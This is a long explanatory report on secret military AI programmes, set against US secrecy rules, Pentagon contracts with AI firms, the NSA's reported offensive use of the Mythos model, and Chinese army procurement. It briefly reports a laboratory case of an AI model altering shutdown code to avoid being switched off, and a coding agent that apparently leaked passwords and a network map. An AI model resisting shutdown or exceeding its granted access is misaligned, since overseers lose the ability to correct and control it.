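# Secret military AI programmes and the danger of a race without rules

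## What is claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces or intelligence services. It includes weapons that pick their own targets and chatbots that draft intelligence reports. Governments keep much of this work classified. Many people now worry that powerful states run secret military AI programmes without safety rules, each afraid of falling behind a rival, and that secrecy and competition together make a serious accident more likely.

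People in different fields have made versions of this claim. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in a working paper that a handful of companies are in one AI race and two superpowers are in another, and that neither race is "in any meaningful sense regulated". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, spoke to New Zealand's public broadcaster for RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025). He believes that the defence departments of all the major arms dealers are already working on autonomous lethal weapons, and he complained that Europe's AI regulations contain "a little clause" exempting military uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that nations keep fielding military AI without binding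 standards for designing, validating or deploying it. Lushenko works at the US Army War College, so the criticism also comes from within the military.

The *New York Times* published *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026) on 12 April 2026, and the Romanian channel Antena 3 relayed it in *Noua cursă a înarmării pentru controlul AI*. By that account, states are competing quietly, on classified budgets. It cites intelligence officials as saying that Chinese, American and Russian agents watch one another's production lines, military demonstrations and arms deals to work out what their rivals are building. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, warned about secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards in British military AI. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported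 that on 27 April 2026 more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

### Four claims in one

These people are not all saying the same thing. Hinton's clause is about rules, the intelligence officials were talking about rivalry and guesswork, and the Google staff were worried about what they could not see. The full claim has four parts:

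1. Hidden military AI programmes exist.
2. Those programmes lack safety rules.
3. Competition makes states cut safety.
4. Opacity raises the chance of accidents.

A secret programme, for this purpose, is one whose existence, or whose purpose, performance and failures, a state withholds from the public and from rivals. A safety rule is a binding requirement to test, review, limit or report on a system, with someone empowered to enforce it. Opacity is the inability of outsiders, above all rivals, to see what a programme can do or how safe it is. (AI researchers often use "opacity" for something else, the difficulty of telling why a model produced a given output. The two problems can pile up, but secrecy causes only one of them.)

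Each part can be true while the others are false. A secret programme can have rules. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon's director of operational testing selects secret acquisition programmes whose tests his office will oversee. An organisation can also cut back on safety without secrecy or a foreign rival. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) describes how the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, was under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition called vortex ring state. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers in April 2000. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

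The parts of the claim also need different kinds of proof. Documents and leaks could establish that a secret programme exists or that it has no rules, but neither fact would show that an accident has become more likely. Showing that requires comparing states under competitive pressure with states that are not, or closed programmes with open ones. Much public argument skips this comparison and treats the discovery of a secret programme as proof of the danger.

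An accident here means harm that nobody ordered. It may come from a malfunction or from a user's misjudgement, as when a commander defers to bad advice from a planning tool. It may also come from a system acting outside its task. RNZ mentions a small laboratory example of this. Palisade Research reported in May 2025 that an OpenAI model had altered shutdown code to avoid being switched off, despite clear instructions.

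This definition leaves out much of what the Google signatories feared, such as mass surveillance, which a government does on purpose. The part that concerns accidents is their remark that AI systems "do make mistakes", which appears in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

"More likely" also needs a baseline, because armed forces already have accidents. Scharre notes that over 5,000 US servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the service. Militaries accept some accidents as a normal part of their work. So the claim has to be that secrecy and racing increase a risk that commanders already accept.

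### Degrees of secrecy

The mildest degree of secrecy is an acknowledged programme with classified details. Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that applied AI to drone strikes, has been public knowledge since at least 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a petition against their company's part in it. A state can acknowledge such a programme without disclosing how often the software is wrong.

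An unacknowledged programme is one whose existence is classified. The United States has a formal category for such work, the special access programme, which has stricter security than is normal for information at the same classification level and limits access to the fewest people necessary. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) gives Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defence, as an example of a programme the Pentagon once kept unacknowledged. The Pentagon must still report unacknowledged programmes to Congress. The exception is "waived" programmes, for which a statute lifts the normal duty to notify and the department may limit its briefings to eight senior members of the defence committees. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), a committee of senior officials reviews every year whether each waived programme still needs that status.

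When a civilian company does military work, by contrast, the company is famous and its product may be on sale to anyone, but the state hides how it uses the product. The Google signatories argued in their letter, quoted by The Next Web, that the company cannot monitor or limit what users do with its model on an air-gapped network, meaning one cut off from the public internet. The News International quoted one organiser as saying that "classified workloads are by definition opaque". According to Quartz (2026), the signatories also asked Google for full disclosure of its current defence contracts. This request suggests that many of them did not know what their employer had already agreed to.

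### What "unregulated" can mean

Somebody who calls military AI unregulated may mean that no international rule covers it. Ferguson is talking about treaties when he says he sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

Hinton's complaint concerns national or regional law. He has also made it more strongly, saying in Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* that all the countries drawing up AI regulations exempt military uses. But an exemption from a civilian AI law is a gap in that law only. Armed forces write rules for themselves, such as the American provision on testing secret acquisition programmes. Whether such internal rules are any good is a fair question, but a separate one from whether they exist.

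Or the speaker may mean that a rule exists and nobody enforces it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, describes how this can happen in the United States. Congress has few staff and limited expertise for overseeing classified work, and the courts largely defer to the executive. AI adds a second obstacle to the secrecy, because even the people who use a model, and often its programmers, cannot tell how it reached a recommendation. Such a rule does not meet the definition of a safety rule given above, because it has no working enforcer.

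It matters which of these a speaker means, because some are easier to check than others. Anyone can read a treaty, and the Pentagon publishes many of its directives, but any record of an inspector halting a secret programme, or failing to, is also secret.

### The kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States has submitted a similar definition to the United Nations, and critics object that it would include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It does cover some old weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar and entered service in the late 1980s. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard weapons of that generation as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. They worry about weapons that depend on modern machine learning, such as the Russian Lancet, a drone that seeks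 out a target and crashes into it and that reportedly includes AI targeting. A model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may have no warning. Some of these drones can also switch between waiting for human approval and acting alone, so the same drone may be an autonomous weapon on only some of its missions.

A decision-support system sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. Maven is one example, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has deployed, is another. A third is ChatBIT, which the Chinese military had demonstrated but apparently not deployed when Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled their list from public data up to 2024. Definitions based on autonomy miss these systems because a person formally makes the choice. The risk is that the person stops exercising judgement, because an officer who sees hundreds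 of recommendations, most of them sound, has little reason to question the next one.

Cyber tools find weaknesses in computer networks, attack them or defend them. Deeks raises the possibility that autonomous American and foreign cyber tools could clash and escalate to an armed conflict without a human decision. Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, expects militaries to adopt AI fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, since software attacks already move at machine speed and need no fuel or supply lines. Cyber tools are also easier to hide than a drone factory.

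The newest kind is the general-purpose model on a classified network. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that on 1 May 2026, four days after the Google letter, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks. The approval covers Impact Level 6, for networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic, which had insisted on guardrails against the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, was not on the list. Its model Claude was already running on classified networks inside a version of Maven, and Breaking Defense relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with significant cyber capabilities. A general-purpose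 model can soon fall into another category as well, as Claude does when it is connected to Maven and becomes part of a decision-support system.

All of this is distinct from a hidden state project to build a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A ministry that secretly trains a model to surpass the commercial ones is competing with AI companies rather than buying from them, and it raises larger fears than a ministry that installs a commercial model on a secret network. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether artificial general intelligence would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities widely. These questions are separate from concerns about, for example, a drone that misidentifies a lorry. People easily confuse the two subjects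 in conversation and often use evidence for one to support claims about the other, but a photograph of a drone swarm is not evidence that a secret laboratory is training a frontier model.

### The security dilemma

The part of the claim about competition rests on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations. In Robert Jervis's standard account from 1978, many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad in itself. The rival may be frightened enough to be deterred, but problems start if it responds.

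Suppose that two states, A and B, guard a shared border with armed drones. In both, software proposes a target and an officer approves the shot, which takes thirty seconds (the numbers are invented). A's generals fear that B will remove its officers, so they remove their own, and A's drones can now fire in two seconds. B would lose any exchange if it still took thirty seconds to fire, so it removes its officers too. Neither side is now faster than the other, and neither has an officer to catch mistakes, such as a drone targeting a bus. Both would have preferred to keep their officers if each could have been sure that the other would do the same.

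In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

Secrecy makes the problem in this example worse. A drone that waits for an officer looks the same from across the border as one that does not, so B cannot tell whether A has made the change, and suspicion alone gives B a reason to match it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who lack better information may overestimate what military AI can do, because they would rather overspend than be underprepared. Likewise, if B believes that A has skipped half its trials to field a system a year early, B has a reason to skip some too, whether or not A has done so.

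None of this is inevitable. Commanders want weapons that work and obey them, which is a strong reason to keep testing, and Glaser allows that a state may sometimes be right to arm even when its rival will respond. Scharre still takes the pressure seriously, though he is among those who deny that it should be called an "arms race". He compares it with high-speed trading, where rival firms' algorithms have helped to cause sudden crashes and regulators now force a halt when prices move too fast. A and B have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on a halt themselves and find a way to check that the other side was keeping to it.

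## What is known about secret military AI work in the United States?

The United States is the easiest major power to examine because it publishes its secrecy rules and journalists can sometimes obtain documents by suing the government. It is therefore a good place to test the claim that hidden military AI programmes exist. The evidence varies in quality. Some comes from official documents, such as contracts and statutes, some from named officials, and a good deal from anonymous sources.

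### How the secrecy works

According to DW, the three main levels of classified information in the United States are confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon uses separate computer networks. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet, SIPRNet carries classified information, and JWICS carries top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped.

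Special access programmes restrict access beyond these levels. FAS describes programmes that contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, each more closely held than the last. The intelligence agencies have their own equivalent, the controlled access programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* notes that many have unclassified names although their substance is secret, while others are unacknowledged. A senior official who is not cleared to know about a project can therefore deny in good faith that it exists.

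Congress hears about most of this work. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must report on special access programmes to the defence committees by 1 March each year. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, these are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, with their defence subcommittees, and no programme may start until 30 days after they receive notice. The secretary can leave information out of the annual report if he decides, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The Code then requires him to give that information, and his reasons, to the chairman and senior minority member of each of the four committees, the eight people who may know about a waived programme. A parallel provision of the Code covers the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Its administrator can also waive the 30-day wait if he explains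 why to the committees' leaders.

The United States funds secret work through what is known as the black budget. *Understanding the "Black Budget"* (Maroni, 1989), a paper for members of Congress, divided it into national intelligence, tactical military intelligence and other special access programmes. Public budget documents may identify such a programme only by a code name, or include its cost in a larger total without listing it separately. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much the United States spends on secret AI.

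Members of Congress complained repeatedly from the mid-1980s about the growing number of secret military programmes and the Pentagon's refusal to hand over information they needed, according to *Defense Acquisition* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. After this pressure, the Pentagon tightened its central oversight. So the Pentagon does respond to Congress, but only when enough members know there is something to ask about.

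### Commercial models on classified networks

The best-documented secret work uses models whose civilian versions are sold to the public. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that it had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It gave few details about the work the companies would do.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to refine their models for military problems such as cybersecurity and autonomous systems. They could receive test datasets and briefings on military missions. In return, they would advise the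 Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. An amendment of 27 February 2026, which took OpenAI's models onto classified networks, provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of that amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the government to produce their equivalent classified-network contracts. Those companies may have no oversight terms, or the terms may be in pages the government has not yet released.

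Even a released document can mislead. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a version of a contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a military request. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and the company had rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract.

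According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for such a model. It is much less clear whether the Pentagon got one. The February amendment keeps the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but all the text under it is redacted.

The agreements that the Pentagon announced with eight companies on 1 May 2026 are also documented in an official source, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (the Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War). Company statements add little. Oracle (2026) largely repeated the Pentagon's phrases about an "AI-first fighting force". The trade outlet DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to run on classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). News organisations disagree about how secret the networks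 are. DW reported that Impact Levels 6 and 7 handle information up to the secret level, but DefenseScoop, the specialist outlet, is probably right in reporting that Level 7 handles top-secret data.

Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), which left Oracle off its list of companies, quoted an anonymous person familiar with one company's agreement. The person said the agreement called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Outsiders cannot check the wording or tell whether the other companies' agreements contain the same clause.

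Members of Congress apparently could not check it either. Elizabeth Warren, a senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to the secretary of defense on 6 July 2026 that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, how it checks that the resulting information is accurate, and how it compares different companies' models. She also asked why it had picked Reflection, a company that had not yet publicly released a model. She pointed out that the Pentagon's announcement gave no evidence of success except a count of how much its staff were using AI. The letter is good evidence of what one senator had not received, but it can't show what the eight committee leaders may have heard in private.

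Reporters have learned some details of how the military uses these models, mostly from unnamed sources. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the record that he did not know whether his company's tools had been used in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The company's safety staff can hardly learn from the case if he does not know.

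The military stopped using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its use, but it was hard even to find out when. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. But in a BBC report carried by La Nación in October as *Es oficial*, several people, some of them anonymous, said that Claude had remained in use until late September for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran, and sources described it as built into Maven.

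The Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. In November a television interviewer asked Michael whether the department was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the other uses Anthropic forbids, as reproduced in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) on the website Freedom Bunker. His answer does not rule out other uses.

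The United States therefore certainly has secret programmes in the sense defined earlier. The government has announced these programmes and named the suppliers, but it withholds how well the models perform, what they have got wrong and much of what they are for.

### Training on classified data

As far as is publicly known, these models have only been used to process classified material, not trained on it. An analyst gives the model a report and asks a question about it, and the model answers without being changed. Training on the report would adjust the numbers inside the model that determine all its later answers, so a fact from the report could then appear in an answer to someone who never saw the report.

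In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. The article's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. The account is unusually specific, but it rests on one unnamed US defence official and so is in the weakest grade of evidence. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a company's model and the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials would start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite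 images, to test whether the training helped.

The plan fits badly with the system of compartments. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* relayed an example from Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center: a model that had learned an agent's name could reveal it to military users without the clearance to know it. Unlike a filing system, a trained model has no separate folders that can be locked to officers who lack access. The Pentagon could train one model for each compartment, but fewer people would then use each model and be in a position to notice its mistakes.

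This was a plan under discussion, and the public evidence does not show that training has begun. The contracts from the lawsuit make the plan more believable, since they provide for refining models and for sharing military test data with the companies. But a company can refine a model on unclassified data, and it can receive a dataset for testing without being allowed to train on an intelligence archive.

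### The National Security Agency and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) is a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Its use of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, is the closest thing in the public record to a secret AI weapons programme. Almost everything known about this use comes from anonymous sources.

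The first account was Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April. Two sources said that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, and one said that its use was spreading within the Defense Department. The sources did not make clear how the agency was using it. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it had named, because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Most of the organisations with access were using it to look for security holes in their own systems.

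By June, the reports had turned from defensive uses to offensive ones. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first tried the model on its own systems, then tested it on Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations. The Financial Times reported the last step. Its sources also said that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechRepublic added that it was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation.

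On 24 June, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cited a US official as saying that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The test was a red-team exercise, in which a government has its own systems attacked to find the weak points. The same day, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA could no longer use a later version of the model, evidently because of limits set by the White House.

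In August the New York Times published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* summarised. It reported that the NSA could use versions of Mythos experimentally despite the wider ban on Anthropic's products. The agency was using the model to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Important tests were under way to see whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament".

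Several news organisations have reported the same broad picture, which makes it fairly credible. However, they may share some sources, who may have their own reasons to talk. Officials who want to keep Mythos benefit if the public believes it is indispensable. Michael, speaking under his own name in May, went no further than calling the model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

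On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, citing AI companies' disclosure of discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) observed that the agency named no company, algorithm or finding. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA had good reason to withhold the details, since they might help an attacker, but foreign governments now know that American companies have found something and have to guess how serious it is.

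### Money and contractors

Procurement records are another source of information, because the government publishes many of its contracts even when it says little about the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, used these records to show that contracts for companies specialising in AI had grown "exponentially" since Project Maven began in 2017, particularly since 2020. Growth was led by Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and runs Maven, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems. Both had increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

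Contract records can show who received money, but rarely whether the product works. The Brennan Center complains that even basic facts about the types of system, their effectiveness and their safety are often hidden from Congress and the public. Some of this secrecy is commercial rather than a result of classification, because many of the systems are proprietary. The center doubts that the Pentagon itself always has the data it would need to monitor them, in which case commercial secrecy would be keeping information from the buyer as well as the public.

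The records can still reveal unannounced work. Jack Poulson, who publishes a newsletter on the subject, wrote about a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations. He also wrote that there had become less transparency around "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that fall outside the normal procurement rules.

Spending totals are harder to trust. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026), a personal blog post, put the Pentagon's AI budget for fiscal 2026 at $13.4 billion, up from $1.8 billion. The two figures may not count the same things, so the sevenfold increase could partly reflect relabelling.

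Contractors also give outsiders a rare view of failures. WIRED reported in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK, that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. The system was on the unclassified network, and there is no evidence that the agent reached a classified one. Far fewer people would know about a similar failure inside a special access programme, and they would risk more by talking to a reporter.

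### Is there a secret state-run frontier model?

The documents and the anonymous accounts both describe the military taking models from companies and adapting them. None of this evidence points to a hidden government project to train a frontier model from scratch.

Officials' behaviour is also evidence that no such project exists. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single company's model. Another official, who asked not to be named, said that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The NSA kept using Mythos while its parent department was trying to drive Anthropic out of its supply chain. An agency with an equally good model of its own would have had much less reason to accept that embarrassment.

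This argument has limits. Michael and the NSA's testers may not be cleared for such a project. A state project might also exist but produce worse models than the commercial ones, in which case everyone would still buy from companies.

The lack of a leak is stronger evidence against a secret frontier project if such a project would probably have come to light by now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially puts the chance that one exists at 10 per cent. If it would have had an even chance of leaking by now, the lack of a leak should lower the estimate to just over 5 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.95). If it would have stayed hidden 95 times out of 100, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips and people, so the chance of discovery is probably closer to the first case, although whether a government could hide such a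 project is a separate question.

Adapting a commercial model is much easier to keep secret than building one from scratch. A few engineers with security clearances could further train a copy of a company's model on classified files inside an accredited data centre, and stop it from refusing certain requests. The result could be a frontier model that no outsider had tested. The absence of leaks is very weak evidence that no such model exists already.

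## What is known about secret military AI work in China, Russia and elsewhere?

The Intercept obtained Pentagon contracts by suing for them, but reporters cannot get Chinese or Russian military contracts that way. Outsiders have to rely on what these armed forces make public for their own reasons, such as purchase notices, patents, journal articles and parades, and on what American officials choose to tell the press. All of these sources should be treated with some suspicion. Governments stage parades to impress people, and an official who wants a bigger drone budget has a reason to exaggerate what a rival's drones can do. Purchase notices are probably the most trustworthy, because a unit that misstates what it needs will get the wrong goods.

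### What the Chinese army buys in public

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), run a procurement website that carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington. A request for proposal describes what a unit wants to buy, and an award notice names the winner and usually the price. The PLA is secretive, but it advertises these requests so that start-ups can bid, because China's state arms makers have historically struggled to develop AI and similar technologies.

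In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They believe this is the largest dataset of its kind used in a public study. They counted 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. The 2,090 contracts with a stated price totalled $535.5 million, and most were small.

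Deciding what counted as AI took some judgement. The researchers searched the notices for Chinese keywords and also had an OpenAI model assess them, and a person settled the disagreements. Their definition takes in virtual-reality platforms, data labelling and hardware that could run AI, so plenty of these contracts are a long way from a weapon. They also found growth. The PLA published 1,039 such notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (The researchers give the rise as 16 per cent, but their own counts work out at 20.)

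China's state-owned arms companies still get larger contracts, worth $747,340 on average, compared with about $170,000 for firms that report no state ownership. But those firms won more contracts than either the state companies or the universities and research institutes. An earlier study of 273 suppliers, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010. A great many civilians therefore work on some small part of Chinese military AI, but few of them can see how the parts fit together.

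Some Chinese contract titles hide what the military is buying. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the PLA, won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". A subsidiary of a state aerospace company won one for a simulator to control "a Certain Type of UAV" (drone). The public could see who won each contract, but not which algorithm or drone it covered. China therefore has secret military AI programmes in the same sense as the United States.

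*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposal from the same two years. PLA units wanted software to find submarines, improve the aim of torpedoes and track satellites. One unit wanted a library of deepfake material, including faces and heads that could be swapped into videos. Another wanted to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing the damage afterwards. Budgets were usually small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that units were trying out prototypes.

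According to the study, the PLA also wants decision-support systems partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officers. That is worrying if those officers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, such as recommending the wrong target, because the PLA already doubts their judgement.

### What the notices leave out

Neither study includes classified documents, and a great deal must be missing. The *New York Times* cited researchers who think China spends about as much as the United States on this technology, and the Pentagon's latest budget request included more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. The contracts with listed prices in the CSET dataset total about $268 million a year. If those researchers are right, these contracts cover about a fiftieth of China's spending. The comparison is rough because the American figure is a request and may cover things that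 the Chinese contracts do not, and about a quarter of the Chinese notices give no price. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

The missing part of the record probably differs from the public part. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the 9,000 requests they studied, and the requests about targeting in space were noticeably shorter and vaguer than the rest. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract can later win contracts that the PLA offers only by invitation. So the public record covers small, early experiments better than finished weapons, which are the systems most likely to kill someone by accident.

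A request also shows only that someone wanted a system. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the proposals had produced a working system or whether the PLA had adopted it. The requests have since disappeared from the web, and CSET left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers will have trouble checking the work. CSET invites readers with questions about a source to contact it.

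Researchers can fill some of the gaps by matching notices with other publications. In January 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study on using AI to direct weapons in automated "kill webs" during a battle at sea. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025) reports that six days later the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice. Either document alone would be weak evidence, since academics publish many ideas that nobody builds. Together they show that the army was willing to pay for this one, but not that the university succeeded.

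### DeepSeek in the army

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models other organisations can run and adapt. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchase records for an article that NDTV ran as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek's models. Only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Cheung and Lau's Jamestown study found dozens of documents over six months with requests for tools built on DeepSeek. The two counts aren't fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters the study before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

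CSET researchers have since found similar requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that in August 2025 one PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Other units wanted to use DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick wrote to influence a debate in Congress about chip exports, so they had a reason to pick striking examples, but they concede that public documents reveal little about the PLA's offensive cyber work.

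A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The purchase notices that name DeepSeek are evidence of the buyers' interest in its models, but they do not establish that the company willingly helped, because a contractor can build a military tool on an open model without asking the company that trained it. The State Department may have other evidence, but the spokesperson gave none in the article, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

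Chinese institutions also make large claims. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison looks more like advertising than measurement, since the planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds for two days and nights.

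Some of the most useful evidence comes from Chinese military researchers who describe problems with their own side's software. Cheung and Lau report that experts at an army academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous craft in the field. The more compact V3 suits these craft better, but it reasons less deeply and sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". Defence institutes have also complained about erratic delays in its responses and tests with too few samples. These researchers gain little by making the software look bad, so they are more believable than a press officer. Their articles also show that people inside the system worry about safety and can say so in print, but reveal little about whether commanders listen or what rules they must follow.

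### Swarms that attack by themselves

Two unnamed US officials told the *New York Times* that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. Available documents support much of this claim.

The request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft fits the officials' account well, as do two dozen tenders and patents seen by Reuters. These show the military trying to make drones recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University, known for its research on military aviation, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions when it targets small, slow aircraft. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to develop a model for reorganising the mission of an underwater swarm. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* points to an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research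 on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. Unless all these organisations are bluffing, the officials are right about the general direction.

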